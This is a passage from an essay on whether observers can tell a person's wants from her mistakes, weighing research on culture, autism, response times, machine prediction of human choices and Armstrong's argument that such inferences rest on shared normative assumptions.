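If Ines understands Mara because they turn wants into actions in the same way, Ines should do worse with people who differ from her in this respect, and worst with machines. Armstrong expected something like this. He thought empathy modules would fail on very strange beings and vary somewhat between cultures. Researchers can test this by comparing people from different cultures, autistic people with non-autistic people, and people with machines, but in each case observer and observed also differ in other ways.

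The prediction is about accuracy, which an experimenter can measure only by knowing the right answer. The best-known research on culture instead measures whether observers from different places explain behaviour in the same way.

### Explanations in Chicago and Mysore

The psychologist Joan Miller, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in the Indian city of Mysore to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. In her 1984 paper, the American adults mentioned the person's lasting traits about twice as often as the Indian adults did, and the circumstances about half as often. Americans still talked more about traits when they explained acts that Indian participants had described, so the difference wasn't simply due to the two groups choosing different kinds of behaviour.

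Miller also interviewed children. Eight-year-olds in the two cities gave similar explanations, but the difference between the cities grew with age, which suggests that people learn how to explain behaviour from those around them. Ines and an observer in Mysore could therefore disagree about Mara despite their common biology, as one would expect from Schulz's objection about culture.

But the distinction between traits and circumstances is different from the one between wants and mistakes. Calling Mara greedy describes what she wants, and calling her weak-willed describes how she plans, yet both are traits. An observer who cites a circumstance, such as the bakery being on her way home, might mean that the smell overpowered her or that anyone who fancied a pastry would have stopped. Two observers could therefore differ in Miller's sense and still split Mara's behaviour into planner and reward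 in the same way.

Later studies found the cultural difference in some tasks but not in others. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng reported in 1994 that an American newspaper attributed two mass murders more to the killers' characters, while a Chinese-language newspaper attributed them more to the killers' situations. In 1999, Douglas Krull and colleagues tested a common error, in which people assume that an essay reflects its writer's opinion even when they know the writer was assigned a side. Chinese and American participants made this error to a similar degree.

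### Reading autistic people

Studies of autism come closer to testing accuracy, because the experimenters often know what the observed person was trying to convey or reacting to. For a long time, researchers mainly asked how well autistic people read others. In 2012, Damian Milton proposed that the difficulty is mutual, because autistic and non-autistic people experience the world so differently. He called this the *double empathy problem*.

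In *Interaction Takes Two* (2016), Edey, Cook and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults act out "coaxing", "mocking", "seducing" and "surprising" by using magnets to move two triangles around a table. Several months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic observers watched 48 of the resulting animations and rated how well each word fitted. The score for an animation was the rating of the intended word minus the average rating of the other three, so random answers would average 0 and the highest possible score was 49.

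Non-autistic observers scored about 2.9 points higher on animations by non-autistic people than on those by autistic people (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.5). For autistic observers the difference was about 0.5 points in the same direction (interval −1.2 to 2.2). Shared architecture predicts the first result, but it also predicts that autistic observers will do better with animations by autistic people, and they did not. The evidence that the two groups of observers differed was weak (p = 0.048). Neither set of animations was easy to read, with average scores of 7.1 and 5.5.

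Edey and colleagues suspect that differences in how people move explain the gap. Autistic people moved the triangles with more abrupt changes in acceleration, and people may learn what a movement means partly by making similar movements themselves.

For *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism* (2016), Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues secretly filmed the real reactions of 40 young men and boys, half of them autistic, as a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, described a series of mishaps or paid them compliments. Thirty non-autistic observers watched the clips without sound and guessed which of these had happened. Another 20 people rated how expressive each reaction was. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much harder the autistic participants' reactions were to identify.

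| What had happened | Extra difficulty with autistic reactions | Were autistic reactions rated less expressive? |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.28 (not significant) | No |
| Waiting | 0.87 | No |
| Mishaps | 1.56 | No |
| Compliments | 1.14 | Yes |

Observers had trouble even when the autistic reactions were just as expressive, so a lack of expression can't explain most of the difference. A conscious stereotype about autism can't explain it either, because none of the observers guessed that some of the people they saw were autistic. But each figure is based on the reactions of only five autistic and five non-autistic people, so a few unusual people could have a large effect on it.

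The same problem is worse in *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), which used two autistic and two non-autistic narrators. As the narrators talked about emotional events in their lives, 81 people from the general population continuously rated how intense each narrator's emotion was. Their ratings followed the narrators' own ratings less closely for autistic narrators than for non-autistic ones when the emotion was happiness (an average correlation of 0.78 against 0.87) or sadness (0.86 against 0.91). The difference was not significant for anger, fear or a neutral story.

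Cheang and colleagues also divided their observers by how many autistic traits they reported. Observers with more of these traits had about as much trouble with the autistic narrators as everyone else, though they should have had less if similarity helps. The questionnaire may be a poor measure of how alike two minds are, but this is one of the few direct tests of whether similarity matters within a group of observers.

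Other studies found no gap, or found that observers read autistic people more accurately. Sheppard and colleagues cite an experiment in which observers identified the facial expressions of autistic and non-autistic people equally well as they retold stories. In another experiment they cite, people relived emotional events from their own lives. Observers identified the autistic people's emotions more accurately, although they found the expressions less natural.

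### The same test in two countries

Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, studied both culture and autism in one experiment. They ran a touch-screen version of the triangle task with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. In Britain, as in Edey's study, non-autistic people were worse at interpreting the animations that autistic people had made. In Japan, the two groups did not differ.

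The Japanese sample was probably large enough to reveal a gap of the size Edey found. Schuster and colleagues think the task may not suit Japanese participants, rather than concluding that autistic and non-autistic people understand each other better in Japan. They suggest that Japanese participants may express less of what they feel through movement and so rely less on movement to read others. They also cite an earlier study in which Japanese and Caucasian adults did equally well on a similar task, though the Caucasian participants were living in Japan and may have adapted.

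If Schuster and colleagues are right, the British gap has more to do with a local way of expressing mental states than with how people turn wants into actions in general. Their finding that performance also differed for animations showing plain actions, rather than mental states, supports this. Observers who struggle to recognise a movement will struggle to infer anything from it, however well they understand the planning behind it.

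### A large study that found no gap

The best-known evidence for the double empathy problem comes from a version of the game of telephone. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and her team had 72 people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, but chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost more details.

In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the study with 311 people at three universities in Britain and the United States. Before collecting the data, they registered their prediction that the mixed chains would again do worse. Each of 54 chains of up to six people passed on a fictional story and a factual passage.

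The mixed chains did as well as the others. For the fictional story, the data were about eight times as likely under a statistical model without chain type as under one that included it, and for the factual passage they were 125 times as likely. These ratios are evidence that mixing made little or no difference, not just a failure to detect one. The only sign of a difference, which nobody had predicted, was that the all-autistic chains lost detail from the story slightly faster.

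Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used the same method with a puzzle toy that people twisted into the shape of a dog and also found no loss in mixed chains. The volunteers appear to be largely the same people, so the study adds a second task but provides little evidence from new people.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied participants differed in so many other ways that being autistic or not mattered less. Some autistic participants may also have hidden their usual way of communicating to fit in. And retelling a story is more one-sided than an ordinary conversation.

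A more basic limitation is that someone can remember and repeat a story without working out what the teller wants. The new result is therefore weak evidence against the prediction about shared architecture, and the 2020 result was weak evidence for it.

### Similarity, familiarity and motivation

These studies give the prediction modest support. Non-autistic people in Britain often find autistic people harder to read than other non-autistic people, at least from movements and faces. But the studies do not show the same advantage for autistic observers reading autistic people, and the gap did not appear in Japan, in the larger chain study or for several emotions. Where the gap does appear, similarity may not be the cause.

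Familiarity could produce much the same pattern. A non-autistic person in Britain has spent most of her life among other non-autistic people, so the people most like her are also the ones she has had most practice with. Many autistic people, however, have had more practice with non-autistic people than with the autistic people they resemble. If both similarity and practice help, the effects could cancel out, which would explain why Edey's autistic observers did equally well with both sets of animations. They would also have done equally well if neither similarity nor practice had any effect on them.

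*The social self*, a review of research on communication, describes a theory that people represent others as points in a "mind-space" whose dimensions are traits, and learn from experience which traits go together and what people with those traits tend to think. On this theory, Ines could understand someone quite unlike herself if she had known enough people of that kind. The experiments in which people learned to predict players with different attitudes to risk or delay suggest that she can, at least when she gets feedback.

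People's own impressions fit the idea that similarity helps. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults. Both groups said they were better at reading people of their own neurotype, and that those people were better at reading them. However, these are beliefs about accuracy, and experiments that measured accuracy have not clearly shown that autistic people read each other better than they read non-autistic people.

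Observers may also try less hard to read people they don't like. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) showed the clips from the 2016 study to new observers, who rated the autistic people less favourably. People whose reactions were easier to identify received better ratings, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies. Observers may instead dislike people because they find them hard to read, or something else about the clips could affect both.

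The larger chain study suggests that people can like each other more without communicating more accurately. People who knew whether the others in their chain were autistic tended to report better rapport, but they passed on no more information. Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains and no better in the all-autistic chains than in the mixed ones, so similarity alone does not explain rapport.

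None of these experiments asked observers to tell a want from a mistake. An observer might misread how an autistic friend shows disappointment but, once she knew what had happened, still correctly judge whether the friend had acted on a want or made a mistake. A better test for Ines would compare observers who have equal practice but plan differently, such as patient and impatient people. It would ask them to explain the choices of agents whose wants and weaknesses the experimenter had programmed.

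### Machines that observe people

A computer program shares far less with Mara than any human observer does. Yet some programs are very good at predicting people, which suggests that prediction doesn't depend on a shared architecture. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a large language model further trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of these experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did.

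Centaur has had an enormous amount of training and bears little resemblance to a brain, which suggests that training can replace similarity when the goal is prediction. But it learns only to approximate people's policy, and a policy doesn't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. However well such a model predicted the chocolate bidder's bids, it couldn't show whether she had an anchoring bias or enjoyed echoing numbers. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the network that predicted behaviour best also inferred rewards that were almost useless.

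A language model would probably give a sensible answer if asked whether Mara's pastry was a lapse. But it would have learned to answer from text in which people judge each other, so its answer would rest on their normative assumptions.

Armstrong's clickbait detector similarly gets its assumptions from programmers, who decide which articles readers would regret opening. Armstrong doesn't object to this, because people agree about a great deal, but he advises programmers to check whether judgements diverge on the subject they are working on. Miller's results show why this check matters, since teams in Chicago and Mysore that labelled the same diary entries as "weakness" or "circumstances" might train detectors that disagreed, and each team would think its own worked properly.

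Programmers could instead try to write the assumption down. Armstrong thinks a full account of human wants is very complex, but he has argued that the rule for extracting it need not be complex. He imagines a rule that scans an agent's program for two parts. The first part takes the agent's history and returns a number. The second takes the first part and the history, and returns an action. If the rule can verify that the agent chooses its actions by running the second part on the first, it returns the first part as the reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero for everything.

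A rule for extracting a reward function from an agent's program might fit on a page even if the reward function is millions of lines long, because the complexity is already in the program and the rule only has to locate it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the rule uses the program and not just the policy. No rule can check every possible program, but a rule only has to work on the programs of interest.

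This rule would return zero if applied to a human brain, because brains aren't cleanly divided into two parts. Armstrong wants a rule made for humans, which could include many assumptions about how people work and could fail on everything else. He argues only that there is no reason in principle why such a rule must be as complex as the wants it extracts. That leaves open how complex it would be and how anyone would find it.

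A short rule may also be the wrong one. Applied to a navigation program that minimises travel time, Armstrong's example could give long journeys as the program's goal, unless it also included an assumption about the sign of the reward.

### Inferring wants from other wants

Even if a machine could tell Mara's wants from her mistakes in everything she did, it would have no information about wants she has never had occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, who presumably doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. We are confident of this without having seen him near one, because a scorpion would threaten other things he almost certainly wants, such as his health.

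De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way. He divides the value of an outcome o to a person into an intrinsic part, r(o), and the difference the person expects it to make to other outcomes she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The sum runs over those other outcomes x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her chance of flu from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss would fall from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her even if she gets nothing from it directly. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer who knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes flu can work this out before she goes to a clinic.

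De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning may wrongly conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, when she wants it for her health. The ambiguity is much like that between wanting pastry and wanting to head for the bakery. The two motives would lead her to act differently only if circumstances changed, for example if the vaccine stopped working. An observer who knows that people usually want vaccines for their health can favor that explanation without waiting for such a change.

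The proposal doesn't remove the need for an assumption about the planner. Suppose a pastry's expected effect on Mara's health is worth −4 to her, but she acts in the evening as if the pastry were worth 2 overall. She may get 6 from the pastry itself, or she may get only 1, in which case its true overall value is −3 and buying it was a mistake. An observer who can choose r(o) freely can interpret any purchase as rational. The method is informative only if the observer already has some idea of what people value for its own sake, and with the scorpion, we get that idea from what we know about people.

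De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do about wants that depend on false beliefs. If someone wants to smoke only because he thinks smoking is harmless, the method can identify that belief, but it can't determine whether helping him means giving him a cigarette.

### People who observe machines

People trying to understand machines risk assuming a similarity that isn't there. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied this in *Human Learning about AI*, a paper from the mid-2020s, and proposed that people judge AI systems by what humans find easy or hard. Someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do difficult ones, so failure at an easy task is strong evidence about a person's general ability, but it may not be for a machine.

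In Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory experiments, participants projected human difficulty onto AI in this way, which distorted their expectations and could lead them to make poor decisions about when to use it. The researchers also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave advice to parents. People lost more trust in the chatbot when its unhelpful answers were further from what a person might have said, even though those answers were no more informative about how good it was.

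In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer another. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to trust them with. Models have changed a great deal since then, so that ranking may no longer hold. But the cause was a mismatch between what the models were good at and what people expected them to be good at, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a more human pattern of abilities.

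These findings fit the prediction that observers who use themselves as a model for another mind will misjudge it when it works differently. Unfamiliarity could also explain the findings, since people have had a lifetime of practice judging human abilities and only a few years with these systems.

The experiments also concern only what machines can do, which is a property of the planner. Mistakes about the planner could still lead to mistakes about what a machine wants. If a colleague solved a very hard problem and then got an easy one wrong, Ines might conclude that he hadn't been trying. The same reasoning about a machine would lead her to treat a limit on its abilities as a sign of what it wants.

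## What agreement and good prediction establish

Ines can find out that she has misjudged a machine's abilities by giving it more questions. Her judgement of Mara seems to pass tests too, since other friends agree with it and Mara mostly does what Ines expects. But passing these tests doesn't establish that Ines knows what Mara wants, because people can agree about someone and predict her well while being wrong about her reward function.

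### Ten friends with one assumption

Agreement is strong evidence when the people who agree make mistakes independently. Suppose each of ten friends has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether Mara's pastry was a lapse, and one friend's error makes another's no more likely. All ten are then about 4,800 times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one. But if all ten get their answer from the same inherited assumption, they will agree whether or not it is right, and the odds that they are right are only seven to three, the same as for one friend.

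To the extent that the friends agree because they share an architecture, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from people's agreement only that people share normative assumptions, which could still be false. Agreement about Mara between observers in Chicago and Mysore would be stronger evidence than agreement between two of her flatmates, because a common upbringing couldn't explain it, though a common biology still could.

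People share false assumptions about physical things too. Many draw the same curved path for the ring that shoots off Saxe's waterslide, but they can correct themselves by sliding a real ring down a model. Mara's friends have no comparable test for her reward function.

Successful predictions don't show which account of a person's wants is correct. Suppose Ines thinks the pastry was a lapse, while another friend, Omar, thinks Mara's wants have changed. If both of their planner-reward pairs are compatible with Mara's policy, they will offer the same odds on any bet about what she will do next, so neither can make money from the other by being right about what she wants.

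Armstrong's empathy and prediction modules could have the same problem. Suppose the empathy module gives every want the wrong sign, and the prediction module predicts that people will do what they want least. The errors cancel and the forecasts are right. If everyone has these two modules, everyone also agrees. Armstrong thinks people predict each other well because the modules evolved together, but they could also have evolved to compensate for each other's mistakes.

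### What a new street can show

Ines could reply that nobody knows Mara's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows it perfectly, and they point out that such an observer can learn nothing more by watching. But Ines has seen Mara on perhaps a few hundred evenings. Many planner-reward pairs that fit those evenings predict different behavior in situations Mara hasn't been in yet, so some of the wrong pairs will make wrong predictions, and Ines can discard them.

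Suppose Mara moves to a street where the bakery sells bread baked elsewhere, so there is no smell. Her friends consider four explanations of her old habit equally likely. The trigger was either the smell of bread or the mere closeness of a pastry, and it either weakened her resolve or changed what she wanted. She will walk past the new bakery on nine evenings in ten if the trigger was the smell, but on only two in ten if it was closeness. On each of the first three evenings, she walks past.

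| Explanation of the old habit | Chance of walking past each evening | Probability before the move | Probability after three evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell weakened her resolve | 90% | 25% | 49.5% |
| Smell changed her wants | 90% | 25% | 49.5% |
| Closeness weakened her resolve | 20% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Closeness changed her wants | 20% | 25% | 0.5% |

The friends are now 99% sure that the smell was responsible, and they can predict Mara's behavior on other streets much better. But the two explanations in which she had a lapse still have a combined probability of 50%, as they did before she moved.

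Successful prediction might seem to favor Ines over Omar. Suppose Ines believes that any smell of food weakens Mara's resolve, while Omar believes that the smell of bread makes her want bread. They walk with her past a chip shop and she buys chips, which Ines expected and Omar didn't. Omar can revise his view and say that any smell of food changes what Mara wants, but most people would credit Ines for predicting the purchase. Kokotajlo's comparison with physics is most persuasive here, since scientists also trust theories that predict new results.

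However, Omar could have held the broader view from the start, and then he would have predicted the chips too. Mara's purchase supports the claim that food smells affect her generally, but both views include that claim, so the purchase does not favour either account of how smells affect her.

Observers can eliminate a planner-reward pair only if it wrongly predicts something Mara does, so they can never eliminate the pairs that predict all her behaviour correctly. These include the reverse of the true pair. Seeing only part of her behaviour leaves more pairs possible than seeing all of it. If friends who have seen little of Mara still agree about her, they must be relying on shared assumptions even more heavily than the theorem implies.

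A mistake that could eventually be discovered may still stay hidden for a long time. *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) presents a formal model of this, without an experiment. In the model, two agents use the same labels but represent what they stand for differently, and each predicts the other using its own representations. In one example, two doctors both talk about "pain", but one learned the concept mainly from patients with injuries and the other mainly from patients whose pain had psychological causes. In a textbook case, they choose the same treatment, and each takes this as a sign that they think alike. In an ambiguous case, one orders a scan and the other a referral, and only then can they discover that they had misunderstood each other.

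The model's observer cannot detect its error while the predicted and actual actions match. The doctors were lucky to encounter an ambiguous case. If Ines and Omar hold planner-reward pairs that predict the same actions in every situation, they will never encounter a case that reveals the difference between the pairs.

### What evolution could have tuned

The assumption that people share might still be true, because natural selection has had a very long time to improve it. But selection can act on an observer's assumption only through its effect on the observer's behaviour. An ancestor who could tell when a neighbour was about to attack was more likely to survive. Two ancestors who predicted the attack equally well would have run away at the same moment, even if they disagreed about what the neighbour wanted.

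People also use their judgements to decide whom to help and how, so two pairs that make the same predictions can still have different consequences. Ines would lead Mara home by another street, and Omar would let her buy the pastry. Selection could therefore favour one reading over the other, but it would favour the one that led to more surviving descendants, which may not be the one that gave Mara more of what she wanted. Suppose a child wants honey above everything else. A parent who wrongly concludes that the child wants to be healthy may raise more surviving children than a parent who understands the child correctly.

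Some researchers explain apparent biases as efficient ways of using limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. This could in principle provide the missing assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that using the explanation this way would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case."

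The case for accuracy is stronger among adults who exchange favours. Someone who keeps giving her neighbours things they don't want will get little in return, so selection might favour people who can tell what help others will welcome. Their accuracy about what others want would then depend on how reliably welcoming help indicates wanting it.

Suppose Ines leads Mara home by another street, and Mara thanks her the next morning. This new evidence lets Ines discard any planner-reward pair that predicted resentment. But thanking Ines is also part of Mara's policy, so every pair compatible with that policy predicts it. On Ines's reading, Mara is grateful because Ines saved her from a lapse. On Omar's, Mara wants different things at different times, and she thanks Ines for acting on what she wants in the morning.

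If Ines had asked at the corner, Mara might have been annoyed. Ines would then have to decide whether to trust the annoyance or the thanks. She could assume that people are grateful for getting what they want, and that they judge best when they are calm. Most people would find these assumptions reasonable, but they are normative, and Mara's thanks can't confirm them.

### Hesitation

A policy describes what Mara chooses but not how long she takes to choose. Two people could always make the same choices but hesitate over different ones, so response times might help an observer distinguish what each person wants.

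In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) used response times to solve a problem much like the theorem's. People often choose differently when they face the same options again. Economists explain this by adding random noise to the utility of each option. Without assumptions about the noise, even the option someone usually chooses may have the lower utility on average. Suppose that 60% of the time, buying a pastry is worth 1 more to Mara than walking on, and the other 40% of the time it is worth 4 less. She usually buys, but on average buying is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 compared with walking on.

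Response times can rule out this kind of case if people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. Mara's refusals would then be much quicker than her purchases, because a gap of 4 is larger than a gap of 1. Let p be the share of occasions on which she buys, and let F(buy, t) and F(refuse, t) be the shares of her purchases and refusals that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that buying has at least as high an average utility as refusing if, for every t,

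F(refuse, t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F(buy, t)

With p at 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5, so if Mara makes 20% of her purchases within two seconds, she can make at most 30% of her refusals within that time. The same 1.5 multiplier must apply for every other length of time. An observer who finds that it does can conclude that buying is worth at least as much to her on average as refusing, whatever the shape of the noise.

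This is a gain, because economists can't observe the noise directly and their assumptions about it can determine their results. But the method doesn't settle whether the noise consists of mistakes or wants. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that it could be errors of perception or temporary changes in taste. The method also assumes that speed depends on utility. If Mara turns into the bakery within a second, something pulled her there strongly. Omar would say it was a strong want, and Ines would say it was a strong smell acting on a weak planner.

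Researchers have disagreed in this way about real data. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found that people who shared money fairly decided faster on average than people who kept most of it, and suggested that fairness might be more intuitive. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) cites the objection that this may be a fallacy of reverse inference, because it treats a fast choice as if only one mental process could have produced it. The fair people might instead have had stronger preferences. Whether a fast choice is evidence about the planner or the reward can therefore depend on the theory used to interpret it.

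Better prediction doesn't decide between such theories. Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, found that response times helped to predict choices between earlier and later payments, and affected the estimates of people's preferences. But the estimated preferences might include a weakness for early payments that people would rather not have. If an observer also counted Mara's hesitations as part of her behaviour, Theorem 1 would apply to the longer record, since for any reward function some planner would produce both her choices and her hesitations.

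### Reading other people's hesitation

Ordinary observers also use hesitation to judge preferences. In the first experiment of *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), 415 people watched films of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the chooser preferred the chosen item, from 0 (no preference) to 50 (strong preference). The average rating fell by about 2.9 points with each extra second, from roughly 36 at three seconds to 19 at nine.

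In a second experiment, 478 people saw the chooser make two decisions and predicted a third. If someone quickly picks a film over a hike but hesitates before picking a film over a museum, she probably prefers the museum to the hike. Participants drew this kind of conclusion even though the chooser had never decided between the two rejected options. In later experiments, participants inferred a stronger preference when they read that the chooser was cautious than when they read that she was careless. So people do take some account of how someone decides when they infer what she wants.

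These experiments show that people interpret hesitation in similar ways, but not that their interpretations are correct. The researchers set the times in the films, so there was no known preference against which to check participants' answers. They also excluded 66 people who had said more than once that the chooser preferred the item left in the bowl. Those people were probably not paying attention, but the rule would also have kept anyone who consistently reversed the preference out of the first experiment's results.

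Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, compared observers' answers with a standard. Sixteen people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. Forty-six observers then saw 12 decisions by each person and estimated that person's ideal division. The table shows how closely the final estimates matched the researchers' measure of the ideal.

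| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation with the measured ideal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Response times | 0.41 |
| Choices | 0.84 |
| Choices and response times | 0.84 |

Observers could learn something from hesitation alone, but when they could also see the choices, hesitation added nothing to their final estimates. With no information, they still did better than chance by guessing that others were like themselves, although they couldn't tell generous people from selfish ones.

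The researchers inferred the measured ideals from the behaviour of the people who had divided the points, assuming that each person valued a division more the closer it was to her ideal. The ideals inferred from choices and those inferred from response times correlated at 0.83. This is good evidence that both reflect the same underlying tendency, but it does not show that the tendency is a want. If someone shared equally because she was afraid of seeming mean, and wished she were bolder, the method would still treat an equal share as her ideal.

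### What Mara says and what her brain does

Mara's friends could ask her what she wants, but her answer is also part of her behavior, so a complete policy would include it and every compatible pair would predict it. Her words are evidence about her reward function only if she knows what she wants and has no stronger reason to say something else, such as a wish to seem disciplined. Even if she is sincere, she may call pastries a mistake at breakfast and a well-earned treat at the counter.

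Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, doubt that such statements describe anything that was there beforehand. On their theory, someone who thinks she is the kind of person who likes rock music has concluded this from her memories and the norms of her groups, rather than by looking up a value in her mind. If they are right, Ines won't get closer to a hidden reward function by questioning Mara more carefully.

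Brain activity is different, because two people could have the same policy and different brains. But as with the program behind Alice's poker call, an observer who looks inside still has to know which signal represents a want. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that the activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, varied with the value of the juices monkeys were choosing between. The researchers had worked out these values from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey was equally likely to choose one drop of one juice or three drops of another, they counted the first juice as three times as valuable.

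The neurons' activity shows that the brain represents something that predicts choice. Researchers can call it what the monkey wants only if they assume that the monkey chooses what it wants, apart from noise. They could instead look for signals of pleasure, but they would need to assume that pleasure corresponds to wanting, and the rats that enjoyed sugar without seeking it give reason to doubt that.

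### Whether there is a fact to find

All of this assumes that Mara has one true reward function, whether or not observers can discover it. Armstrong doubts this. He regards splitting a person into a planner and a reward function as a stance we adopt rather than a natural fact about the world. When critics tell him that the assumptions he calls unprovable are obviously true, he sees mainly a difference of emphasis. He chooses to accept the assumptions because they fit our intuitions, while his critics take the same fit as a sign that they are true. The difference matters more when intuitions conflict. If Ines and Omar disagree, a realist thinks at least one of them is mistaken, but on Armstrong's view they may only have adopted different stances.

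Armstrong takes the idea of a stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting what it will do on that basis. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that this can reveal real patterns. Data contains a pattern if it can be described more briefly than by listing every item. "Mara wants to eat well" summarises many facts about her shopping, cooking and plans, so on this view it describes a real pattern in her behaviour.

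But Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person, and that there might be no deeper fact to show which had found her real beliefs. He would presumably say the same about Ines and Omar. That isn't a problem for someone who only wants to predict Mara. Armstrong wants to know which preferences to satisfy, so he has to choose between their readings even if no fact makes either one true.

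A commenter on Armstrong's argument compared values to the files on a computer disk. A physicist could simulate every particle in the computer without mentioning files, and could describe the same particles in many other ways. Nobody concludes that computers have no files. We could define files roughly as what appears when someone clicks on the file viewer, although we would have to say what counts as a click. Similarly, we could define a person's values roughly as what her actions promote better than most other possible actions would, although we would have to say which actions were possible.

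The comparison shows that something can be real even if physics doesn't force us to describe it. It is less helpful when we have to choose between two descriptions. Engineers designed computers to have files, so they can check the design if they disagree about where a file ends, but there is no design to check for Mara. The rough definition of values also counts against any interpretation in which she often acts against what she wants.

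A realist can answer that the brain has a design we can discover, even without a designer. Suppose Mara's brain stores a value for pastry and uses it whenever she plans. Omar is right if the smell of bread raises that value and the higher value makes her turn towards the bakery, while Ines is right if the smell makes her turn even though the value stays low. Her behaviour could be identical in both cases, so the difference between them would be a fact about her wants that isn't in her policy.

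This is the best reason to think that Ines and Omar disagree about something real. But it depends on Mara's brain having a single value that plays this role. If it has several, the smell might raise one and leave another unchanged, and Ines and Omar could each point to the one that supported their view. They could then agree on every fact about Mara's brain and still disagree about which part represents what she wants.

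Leibo and colleagues think people mostly act by completing a pattern, as a language model does, and so do whatever they take to be usual for someone like them in those circumstances. They reject the idea that an inner value causes behaviour. On this view, preferences are products of experience and social learning. They cite research on the Hadza of Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows. An outsider could describe the bow makers as trading one feature of a bow against another, but the makers didn't know about some of these trade-offs, and most explained their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

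This theory partly resembles the zero-reward pair, in which the planner produces Mara's policy without using a reward function. But it also explains where the policy came from and predicts that a different upbringing would have changed it. Leibo and colleagues argue that it is simpler than theories that need both a mechanism for maximising reward and a separate account of what each person finds rewarding. That is hard to judge because the network that completes the patterns must contain a great deal of detail about a person's culture.

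They also object that inverse reinforcement learning can't explain someone who switches from rock to electronic music, because it assumes rewards stay the same. Many methods do assume this, but a reward function can depend on what a person has heard before, just as Mara's can depend on the smell of bread.

If Leibo and colleagues are right, Mara's friends are also more than observers, because she learns what kind of person she is partly from them. If they keep telling her that she doesn't really want pastries, she may come to think of herself as someone who doesn't, and act accordingly. Their shared judgement could then become true because they kept repeating it to her, even if it was false at first.
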